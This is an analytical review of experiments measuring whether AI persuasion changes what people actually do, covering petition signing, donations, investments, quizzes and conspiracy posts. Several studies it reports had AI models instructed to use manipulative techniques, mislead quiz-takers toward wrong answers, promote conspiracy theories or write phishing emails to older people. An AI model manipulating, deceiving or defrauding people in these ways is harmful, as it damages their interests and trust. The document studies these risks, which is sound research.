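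The larger effect on signing in March may not be due to better strategies. In both experiments, the researchers used the prompt that asks for facts about the petition's subject, and its effect rose from about 12 to 16.2 percentage points. More than half of the overall increase therefore occurred without a change of prompt. The March experiment also used some newer models, two new petitions and a new sample, any of which could have contributed.

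The table's figures for behaviour and attitudes can't be compared directly, because 19.7 is in percentage points and 0.15 is in standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome such as signing has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who say yes. This standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so the March effect on signing is at least 0.197 ÷ 0.5 = 0.39 standard deviations, and the September effect is at least 0.26. Measured this way, the AI still had a larger effect on signing than on support, but only two or three times as large.

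This reverses the usual pattern. In the meta-analyses by Webb and Sheeran and others, behaviour changed less than the attitude or intention behind it. One reason may be that the AI was told to get a signature rather than to raise support. The seven-point scale is also coarse, so someone who moves from mild to firm agreement may tick the same box both times.

A rough calculation suggests that the change in support explains only part of the increase in signing. If people sign once their support passes a fixed level, support follows a bell curve, and the AI raises everyone's support by 0.15 standard deviations, at most 6% of people would cross that level. The remaining 14 percentage points or so would have to come from something else in the conversation, such as the AI's request or the time spent thinking about the petition.

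### How much the missing correlation can tell us

The correlation between the conditions' effects on support and their effects on signing was 0.05 in September and 0.18 in March, neither significantly different from zero. The September analysis was exploratory, but the researchers preregistered the March one, publicly committing to it before they collected the data.

A correlation based on so few points is very uncertain. The usual way to work out how uncertain is a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which Lane sets out in an online statistics textbook. It converts the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose errors roughly follow a bell curve:

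*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

With *n* conditions, the standard error of *z* is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for *z*, and reversing the formula converts its ends back into correlations.

| Step | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions (*n*) | 15 | 8 |
| Correlation (*r*) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Converted to *z* | 0.050 | 0.182 |
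| Standard error | 1 ÷ √12 = 0.289 | 1 ÷ √5 = 0.447 |
| 95% interval for *z* | −0.516 to 0.616 | −0.695 to 1.059 |
| 95% interval for *r* | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

Both intervals run from a sizeable negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one. Combining the experiments, with more weight on September because it had more conditions, gives a correlation of 0.09 and an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. This means that in a random pair of conditions, the one with the larger effect on support could also have the larger effect on signing anywhere from 38% to 67% of the time. At the low end, testing attitudes would predict behaviour worse than chance, and at the high end it would predict it nearly as well as changes in intention did in Webb and Sheeran's review (69%).

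Even these intervals are probably too narrow for September, because the method treats the 15 conditions as independent when they are combinations of the same five models and three types of instruction.

Chance also weakens a correlation, because when conditions barely differ in their real effects on signing, most of the observed differences are noise. This is a serious problem for the September experiment, which had only about 430 people in each condition, so the estimated share who signed could easily be off by two percentage points in either direction. The prompts with facts about the subject and the random prompts had nearly the same effect on signing, about 12 and 13 points. If the 15 conditions really differed by only a point or two, the correlation would have come out near zero even if support and signing were closely linked.

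The March experiment is stronger here, because its eight strategies differed in their effects on signing by more than chance would produce (χ² = 22.42, where noise alone would give about 7). This implies that roughly 70% of the variation in those effects was real. Noise in the signing estimates would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 only to about 0.5, so it is not the main reason for the low observed correlation. The problem with the March experiment is that it tested only eight strategies.

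O'Keefe's review found that attitudes were a good guide to which message would change behaviour more, which also gives some reason to doubt that the true correlation is zero. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues cite that review and the Swiss study of citizenship referendums as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond. Both are odd choices, given O'Keefe's finding and how close the Swiss survey came to the real votes.

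### What the correlation leaves out about individuals

As with the two refund messages, people who change their minds may be more likely to sign even when there is a precise correlation of zero across conditions. Suppose that one chatbot recites facts, another presses for a pledge, and each talks to 100 people. The chatbot that recites facts makes 40 people more favourable to the petition. Of these, 20 sign, as do 18 of the other 60. The chatbot that presses for a pledge makes only 20 people more favourable. Of these, 10 sign, as do 28 of the other 80. Both chatbots get 38 signatures, although in each group the people who become more favourable are more likely to sign than the rest.

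Both chatbots collected 38 signatures, although the one that used facts changed twice as many minds. Across the two chatbots, then, effects on support do not predict effects on signing. Yet with either chatbot, half of the people who became more favourable signed, compared with about a third of the rest. The correlation across conditions helps someone choose between chatbots, but it does little to explain why any one person signed.

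*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a later paper, cites the petition result alongside a similar finding of its own. Personalising an AI changed how much it influenced people's decisions, but the researchers detected no change in how people rated the AI. The two findings are only loosely similar, because how people rate an AI is different from what they think about the question under discussion.

### Facts changed minds but did not bring in more signatures

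The petition experiments provide a better test of whether attitude change reliably predicts behaviour change, because it doesn't depend on a correlation between a handful of points. Several studies, including the large one by Hackenburg and colleagues on political issues, had found that AI changes attitudes most when it is instructed to fill the conversation with facts. The petition experiments tested whether the same instruction also produces the most signatures.

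In the September experiment, telling the models to give facts about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, nearly three times as much as the random prompts did. But it raised the share of people who signed by about one percentage point less than the random prompts did. Each group had roughly 2,100 people, enough to rule out that facts increased signing by more than two or three points over the random prompts.

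The September result is evidence against a strong link between support and signing, but not against a modest one. The facts produced only 0.13 standard deviations more support than the random prompts. If behaviour moved half as much as attitudes, in line with what Webb and Sheeran found for intentions, the facts would increase signing by at most three percentage points, which is about the smallest difference the experiment could have detected.

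In March, the same prompt was again among the best for changing attitudes, but this time it was the worst of the eight for signing. It added 16.2 percentage points to the signing rate, against an average of about 20 for the other strategies. A four-point gap between groups of about 1,000 and 7,000 people is larger than chance would normally produce. The researchers had planned in advance to examine the role of information, so they did not pick out the lowest figure afterwards. A campaign that chose its prompt by testing attitudes could well have chosen this one, and it would have collected about a fifth fewer extra signatures than with the average alternative.

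The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. For September, Fisher's method gives intervals of 0.64 to 0.96 for learning and support and −0.61 to 0.39 for learning and signing. These intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that learning is more closely tied to support than to signing, but the March intervals do overlap.

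People who have just changed their minds may be more likely to say that they learned something, which would inflate the link between reported learning and support. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from an overlapping team, counted the checkable claims in each conversation instead of asking participants what they had learned. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude change across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The case that information drives attitude change therefore does not depend on self-reports.

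Facts may still be able to change behaviour. The prompt that did worst in March supplied facts about the issue, such as how farmers keep pigs. Another of the eight strategies supplied facts about what one person's action achieves, and it did better on signing. The compatibility principle would predict this, since the second kind of fact concerns the act itself. The team later used that strategy to ask for charitable donations, and the AI raised more money than professional canvassers.

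### Eight ways to get a signature

The March strategies came from research on persuasion, including several of the techniques that psychologists and campaigners have tried on people without AI.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Choose freely among the seven below | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Agree when, where and how the person would act | +21.2 pp |
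| Commitment escalation | Lead them from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe them as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have them imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
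| Facts about impact | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | Present evidence and expert findings on the cause | +16.2 pp |

The strategies differ overall, but it is uncertain which works best. The combination beat implementation intentions by 2.5 points, a gap that chance could produce with about 1,000 people in each group. The models seem to have followed their instructions. For example, people who talked to a model instructed to arouse emotion tended to report strong feelings, and the combination scored highly on nearly all of the techniques.

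The success of implementation intentions is puzzling if they work by reminding people to act at a chosen moment, because participants could sign almost as soon as the conversation ended and had little to forget. Perhaps talking about how to sign made signing seem easier or already settled, or perhaps the request for a signature was clearer when the model discussed signing in detail than when it discussed the issue.

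The strategies tested by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues differed by broadly similar amounts in their effects on attitudes and behaviour, although the researchers conclude that the choice of strategy may matter much more for attitudes. The most effective strategy raised support by 0.25 standard deviations and the least effective by 0.02, a gap of 0.23. For signing, the gap between best and worst was 7.5 percentage points, which is at least 0.15 standard deviations. Ratios exaggerate the contrast, with the best strategy doing more than ten times as well as the worst for support but only about one and a half times as well for signing.

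Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, while some had no significant effect on support. Most of the effect on signing therefore seems to come from something the strategies had in common, and all of them involved several minutes of conversation in which an AI tried to persuade people to sign the petition. If that is what matters, the researchers are probably right that a campaign would gain more from getting people into a conversation than from perfecting what the AI says in it.

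### Supporters signed, and others changed their minds

The researchers also split participants by their initial view of the petition. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support it, and changed behaviour mainly among people who did.

This could explain why effects on support and signing were not clearly related, since the decision model implies that a change of view affects behaviour most among people who were already close to acting. A good argument may make someone who opposes a petition neutral, but neutral people rarely sign, while someone who already agrees with it may only need to be asked.

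This result calls for caution, partly because the analysis was exploratory. The researchers also counted people as supporters only if they rated their agreement above 5 out of 7, so the other group included some people who mildly agreed. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, although a robustness check suggested that this did not explain the pattern.

Signing may also have increased more among supporters partly because they were more likely to sign in the first place. Suppose that 5% of non-supporters and 40% of supporters would sign anyway, and that the AI doubles the odds of signing for everyone. The share who sign then rises by about 4.5 percentage points among non-supporters and 17 among supporters, even though the AI has the same effect on the odds in both groups. This makes no difference to a campaign that only wants more signatures, but the larger increase does not prove that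 supporters are more susceptible.

The pattern matters for interpreting small effects on attitudes. An AI that left supporters' opinions unchanged would look harmless on a questionnaire, even if it led thousands of them to sign petitions, donate or protest.

### A small act by people paid to listen

Signing a petition took a minute or two and required little more than an email address, though participants might then receive some unwanted messages. The researchers found effects similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers. But a canvasser in the street first has to get people to stop, whereas these participants had already agreed through Prolific to hold a conversation in return for money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more broadly that persuasive ability may be hard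 to turn into real-world influence.

In the other September outcomes, the effect seemed to shrink as the act required more money or effort. The AI made people 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the petition's organisation rather than send it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, a choice that cost them nothing. When the money came out of their own bonus, the AI raised the share they gave away by 4.9 points. In the clicking task, which took effort, it added 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, worth about 7p to the charity. The likelihood of choosing a charity and the share of a bonus given away are different kinds of quantity, so the comparison is only suggestive. The most anyone could give away was a £4 bonus that they had not had before the study, and an AI that can persuade people to give up a few pence of it may not be able to persuade them to give up their savings.

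## What do other AI experiments that record actions show?

The petition experiments come from one team and one country, and most of their results concern one kind of act. Other researchers have recorded what people did after an AI advised them on investments, asked them for money or steered them towards a wrong answer. Google DeepMind ran the largest set of experiments, but the results need careful reading because some of the measures of action overlap with the measures of belief.

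### Policies, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. For some of them, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as playing on fear or guilt. For the others, it had instructions not to deceive. The rest of the participants, the control group, turned over flip cards with short written arguments.

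The cards were one-sided too, so everyone received a case for one side, and the measured effect is what a conversation adds to reading. In the petition experiments, the control group talked about something irrelevant, so the effect included simply hearing about the cause. An odds ratio of 1 here means that the AI did no better than the cards, which may themselves have changed many people's minds.

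The researchers turned the ratings into two yes-or-no measures of belief. People who began neutral or on the side the AI was promoting had a *strengthened* belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who began on the other side had a *flipped* belief if they crossed the midpoint. In finance, the "belief" was how to divide an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, it was a preference between two supplements.

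Participants then had two chances to act on their final view.

| Subject | Act in principle | Act with money |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sign a petition anonymously | Give part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Ask to discuss the chosen investments with an adviser | Stake some of an extra £1 bonus on them |
| Health | Ask to discuss the chosen supplement with an adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of it |

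The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and participants learned this only at the end. In the policy experiments, the researchers stopped people from leaving the browser window so they could not look the groups up. Akbulut and colleagues call the design *incentive-compatible*, meaning that participants' choices have consequences for them, so answering insincerely would leave them worse off. That fairly describes what participants believed, and their choices should depend on what they believed the stakes were. But nobody could act on real knowledge of a charity or fund, or on loyalty to one.

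The next table compares the flip cards with the AI instructed to manipulate. Each cell gives the share of people after the cards, the share after the AI, and the odds ratio in brackets. An asterisk marks odds ratios whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47%, 56% (1.46) | 17%, 49% (4.76) | 58%, 59% (1.04*) |
| Flipped belief | 31%, 49% (2.10) | 35%, 65% (3.44) | 46%, 55% (1.42) |
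| Act in principle | 34%, 40% (1.34) | 17%, 20% (1.20*) | 20%, 21% (1.07*) |
| Act with money | 12%, 15% (1.25*) | 52%, 62% (1.52) | 10%, 11% (1.16*) |

In finance, the AI had a large effect on how people divided the imaginary £1,000 and a smaller but clear effect on whether they staked their bonus. Measured in log odds ratios, the effect on staking the bonus was about a third of the effect on whether people's beliefs flipped.

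The health results are compatible with the same weak link between belief and money as in finance. More people flipped their beliefs, but the share who paid for a trial did not rise significantly. If flipped beliefs had led to payment at the same rate as in finance, the odds ratio for paying would have been only about 1.13. The estimate was 1.16, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.53. The experiment was too small to distinguish such a small effect from none, so it does not establish that beliefs changed without affecting action.

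The finance result is ambiguous for a different reason. The researchers counted anyone who staked some of the bonus on their own final allocation, whichever fund it favoured, so they would have included someone who ignored the AI's advice but felt more confident about investing afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did, which could raise their confidence without changing which fund they preferred.

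The odds ratio is larger for finance than for health because the finance cards strengthened so few participants' views. It doesn't show that people were easier to persuade about money. After talking to the AI, 49% of the relevant participants strengthened their view in finance, compared with 59% in health. The health cards quoted reviews from supposed focus groups, and Akbulut and colleagues think participants may have found these more appealing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive when it talked about health.

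### Petitions that matched people's final views

The way the researchers counted signatures in the policy experiments guaranteed that belief and action would appear to rise together to some extent. They showed each person a petition that matched that person's final view, for or against a policy such as high-speed rail, but counted only signatures on petitions that matched the AI's goal. When the AI won someone over, that person's signature became eligible to be counted, even if they were no keener on signing petitions than before.

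The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If everyone who began neutral or on the promoted side ended there, about 69% of the card group and 77% of the AI group would have seen the petition that counted. In the card group, 34% of all participants signed it, or 49% of those who saw it. At that rate, 38% of all participants in the AI group would have signed, compared with the 40% who did. Changed views alone could therefore explain about four of the seven percentage points by which the AI raised signing, even if the people who saw the petition were no more likely to sign it.

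The count is still a valid measure of what a campaign would gain, because a campaign benefits when opponents become supporters. But it is weak evidence that belief change and behaviour change are linked, since the scoring itself links them. The same applies to the gifts, because the campaign group people could give to also matched their final view.

### More commitment with less belief change in India

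In the policy and health experiments, fewer Indian participants than British or American ones strengthened their beliefs, but Indian participants were more likely to act, both in principle and with money. Of the 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 were statistically significant.

These differences between countries do not show that the AI had a larger effect on Indian participants, because Akbulut and colleagues combined the AI groups with the flip-card groups for these tests. The tests compare how often people in each country committed after any one-sided case. The policies also differed by country. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, while Americans considered subjects such as public broadcasting and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Part of the gap in the policy experiments may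 therefore reflect the topics.

### Trying to manipulate people and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to manipulate (how often it tries) from its *efficacy* (how much people's beliefs or actions change). They measured propensity by using another language model to check every AI response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not.

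In the policy experiments, manipulation instructions led the AI to make more than three times as many manipulation attempts, but almost no more people acted. With the instructions, 40% of people signed and 14.7% gave money, compared with 39% and 14.6% without them. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this is good evidence that adding cues of this kind did little to make people act on these subjects.

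The researchers also found that beliefs changed slightly less in individual conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and slightly more in those that maligned other groups or sowed doubt about people's surroundings. No cue was associated with behaviour. These correlations are harder to interpret, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The judge's errors can also hide a real association. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear-cut examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

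In other subjects, manipulation instructions did make the model better at changing beliefs. In health, 55% of people with opposing views switched sides when the model had the instructions, compared with 41% when it did not, but the shares who paid for a trial were nearly the same, at 11% and 10%. The researchers did not count cues outside the policy experiments, so they cannot say whether the cues caused the difference in beliefs.

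How often a model tries to manipulate may also depend heavily on whether the listener is human or simulated, which matters for benchmarks that use simulated listeners. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with the instructions and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them.

### A contest with professional fundraisers

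*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment in which 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and some with one of 18 professional canvassers. A control group talked with an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

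The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The 14.7-point difference is more informative about persuasive skill than either figure, because both groups had spent several minutes discussing the charity with a persuader seeking a donation. The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more of the bonus.

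The experiment did not use attitude change as an outcome, so it cannot show whether donors changed their minds about the charity. The closest comparison is a separate experiment in the same paper, in which canvassers from the same industry argued about British policies. They shifted attitudes by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The AI therefore outperformed canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising money, so the attitude results would have correctly identified the better fundraiser. However, the AI received different instructions in the two experiments, so comparing them is not a reliable test of whether attitude change predicts donations.

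For the policy debates, the models were told to supply information about the issue. For the donations, Claude was told to explain concretely what a single gift achieves, because that strategy had done better than facts about the issue in the petition experiments. In the decision model, facts about what a pound buys raise the value of giving it, whereas facts about child poverty can make someone more concerned without making them surer that their own pound would help.

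This explanation is plausible but untested, because Claude used only one prompt in the donation experiment. Something else in the conversation may have led people to donate. Participants rated their partner on seven techniques, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. The gap was larger for settling when and how to give (15.0 points) and for leading people towards a commitment (12.6) than for explaining the impact of a gift (10.3). The researchers point out that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything.

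The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage too. They had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and were talking to strangers, so the result does not show that AI would outperform them in person on a doorstep. The result also concerns a bonus of £1. The researchers call this consequential but low-stakes, and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring donations.

### What remained months later

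In September 2026 the same team contacted everyone again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their attitudes five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero.

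A small effect that lasts for months is some evidence that the original change was not just politeness towards the researchers. But the effect declined steeply, and much less remained than did a month after the earlier conversations with GPT-4o.

People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The difference between the two was 1.4 percentage points of the bonus (−2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of the original gap could have remained. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

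It matters less if the effect of persuasion fades after the person has acted. A changed view of a policy has to last until the vote to affect it, but Save the Children keeps a donation made at the end of the conversation, whatever the donor thinks later.

The second donation is also a small test of the foot-in-the-door effect and cognitive dissonance. Claude's partners had given more than the canvassers' partners the first time, so either process should have led them to give more the second time too. The follow-up found no sign of this, though it could have missed a small effect.

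### When a wrong answer costs money

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, made it expensive to give an answer just to please the persuader. They paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question, while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money by succeeding. On each question, chance decided whether the partner argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Of the 888 people who took the quiz, 180 did so alone. (The other 708 supplied the only estimate for behaviour in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues.)

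| Who was persuading | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Liu and colleagues also report the compliance rate, or how often people chose the promoted answer, which was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human partners. This rate includes answers people would have chosen without any persuasion. People taking the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so a partner meant to promote wrong answers would have a compliance rate of about 30% even if they said nothing. When Claude misled people, they got about 15 more questions wrong in every 100, twice the effect of human partners.

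The study cannot show whether people act on what they believe, because choosing a quiz answer is so close to stating a belief. It does show that an AI can change people's answers even when they have a financial reason to be correct, so the large shifts in other experiments are less likely to be mostly insincere.

People also became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. On the first question, their compliance was about 13 percentage points higher with Claude than with human partners, and this gap shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, but it did not fall in this way with human partners. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 lowered people's accuracy by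 17.5 percentage points when it misled them, and its influence also declined over the quiz. Experiments with a single conversation on a single subject give people little chance to learn that an adviser is unreliable.

### Believing a theory and posting about it

The widest gap between a change in belief and a change in what people would do comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

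The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four leading models, added a measure of public behaviour. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers thought it would be unethical to cause people to spread conspiracy theories, so nobody posted anything and the outcome is participants' stated intention to share their posts. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

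| Model | Change in belief | Change in share who would post in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | +8.8 pp (not significant) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | +8.5 pp (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | +4.1 pp (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | −20.8 pp |

GPT-5.2 is the exception because it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. The other three models produced large changes in belief and small, uncertain changes in posting. When the models argued against the theories, belief changed by similar amounts, but posting changed much more. Across all four models, the share of participants who would post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against rose by 22.2 points.

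Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who has moved from 50% to 70% sure may therefore still keep quiet. In the decision model, posting in favour carries a penalty that private belief does not. The size of individual changes may also contribute. If people change what they post only after a large change of mind, equal average changes in belief could lead to different amounts of posting. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour, and the fourth experiment repeated this pattern.

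That cannot be the whole explanation, because arguing against a theory had more effect on posting even among people whose belief did not move in the AI's direction. Perhaps a good counterargument makes people reluctant to commit themselves publicly even when it doesn't change their private view.

People whose belief changed more also tended to change their posts and willingness to share more, with correlations of 0.41 when the AI promoted the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. These are higher than the average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and behaviour in the older literature, but the comparison makes them look stronger than they are, because people answered the questions about belief and the outcomes in the same session, and only one of the outcomes resembled an act.

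The paper also reports that arguing against theories shifted posting 28 times as much as promoting them. That figure includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to promote anything. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, the ratio was about three.

### Donation appeals and phishing emails

Written messages have so far produced smaller effects than conversations, at least on donations. Caffier and colleagues showed people six short social media posts for six real American cancer charities and let them divide a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote half of the posts. In the first experiment (658 participants), students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the other half. In the second (642 participants), members of the public wrote them and could win $10 for a successful appeal.

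In the first experiment, the average AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human-written post 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The differences were about 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent per post. AI-written posts attracted a larger share of the money, but because everyone saw both kinds of post, the results don't show whether they increased the total.

Caffier and colleagues also asked readers to rate how persuasive each post was. The AI's posts received higher ratings and more donations, but the correlation between individual posts' ratings and donations was only 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The ratings also did not reflect the benefit of tailoring. In the second experiment, posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general ones, but readers rated the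 AI's tailored and general posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

Researchers studying fraud cannot ethically let people hand over passwords or money. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 older volunteers who knew they were in a study about emails were sent phishing messages written by AI. Some clicked the link, which led to a page explaining the study. Clicking is much closer to handing over a password or money than giving a rating is, but it is still several steps away.

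*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) was further from measuring behaviour. It asked participants how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed, because the researchers considered it too ethically fraught to measure directly how well personalised emails work on their targets. People with a busy inbox may not respond to an email even if it seemed unsuspicious in the study, and they may fall for a suspicious one if they are not paying attention.

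Other studies ask people to make choices in made-up situations. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested participants on financial and emotional decisions. A choice in a scenario is more specific than an attitude, but unless it has real consequences for the participant, it is closer to an intention than to an action.

Some figures that look like records of human behaviour come from language models. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models playing the part of donors gave an average of between $0.63 and $0.76 out of $2. The models had no money to lose, so the amounts should not count as evidence about what people would give.

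### The experiments side by side

The effects in the last column are not comparable because each experiment compared the AI with something different: flip cards, professional canvassers, an unrelated chat, working alone, human-written posts or people's own earlier answers.

| Study | Belief outcome | Action outcome | Real or simulated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | View of a policy | Signing a petition; giving from a £3 bonus | Participants believed it was real; campaign groups invented | Belief and signing rose; giving did not rise significantly |
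| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Division of an imaginary £1,000 | Staking a £1 bonus | Participants believed it was real; funds invented | Large change in belief; staking rose from 52% to 62% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, health | Preference between two supplements | Giving up a bonus for a trial | Participants believed it was real; supplements invented | More flipped beliefs; no significant change in paying |
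| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, donations | None | Giving from a £1 bonus | Real | AI +21.3 pp of the bonus; canvassers +6.6 pp |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, follow-up | Attitudes to policies after 5 to 10 months | Giving from a new £1 bonus after about 4.5 months | Real | Effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points; no detectable effect on giving |
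| Liu and colleagues | Same as the action | Answers in a paid quiz | Real (lost earnings) | Misleading AI cut correct answers by 15.1 pp |
| Costello and colleagues, fourth experiment | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Writing a mock post and saying whether they would share it | None | Three of four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points; posting in favour did not rise significantly |
| Caffier and colleagues | None (rated how persuasive posts were) | Dividing a $0.10 bonus | Real | AI-written posts received 1.5 and 2.8 pp more of the bonus |
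| *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* | None | Clicking a link in an email | Simulated (harmless link) | Some recipients clicked |

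## Do the effects hold when nobody is paid to listen?

Almost everyone in these AI experiments had signed up for a paid study, but a campaign or a fraudster has to get people's attention first. When campaigns have texted strangers to offer them a chat with an AI, only about one in a hundred has accepted, so a large effect in an experiment can be tiny when averaged over everyone contacted.

### From an experiment to a population

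For a conversation to change what a population does, somebody has to reach people with an offer, and they have to engage with it. The conversation has to move them. They then need a chance to act, and have to take it before the effect fades or the other side talks them round. In rough terms:

extra acts = people offered × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect left when they can act

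These factors multiply, so one small factor keeps the total small even if the others are large. Experiments usually measure only the effect on people who engage. Researchers bring the other factors close to 1 by paying people to take part and asking them to answer or act immediately.

Even that effect may be smaller outside an experiment, where persuaders cannot always hide what they are doing. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in their first message if a voter is texting with a virtual assistant, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may do little to reduce its effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot was no more persuasive when it called itself human. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency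 for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, that a campaign's chatbot changed attitudes less when participants knew that its purpose was to persuade them.

Fading matters most when people cannot act until much later, as in the months before an election. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for a policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. About as much remained a month after the British conversations with GPT-4o, and less remained after five to ten months in the September 2026 follow-up.

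The other side may also respond. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Like fading, corrections matter less once people have signed or donated.

### A million offers

Suppose a campaign offers a million people a conversation about a petition, and 2% of them complete the conversation. If signing rises by 19.7 percentage points among those 20,000 people, as it did in the second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the campaign gains 3,940 additional signatures, equal to about 0.4% of the people it approached.

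| Share who complete the conversation | Conversations | Extra signatures | Share of everyone offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 394 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,970 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 3,940 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 19,700 | 2% |
| 100%, as in a paid study | 1,000,000 | 197,000 | 19.7% |

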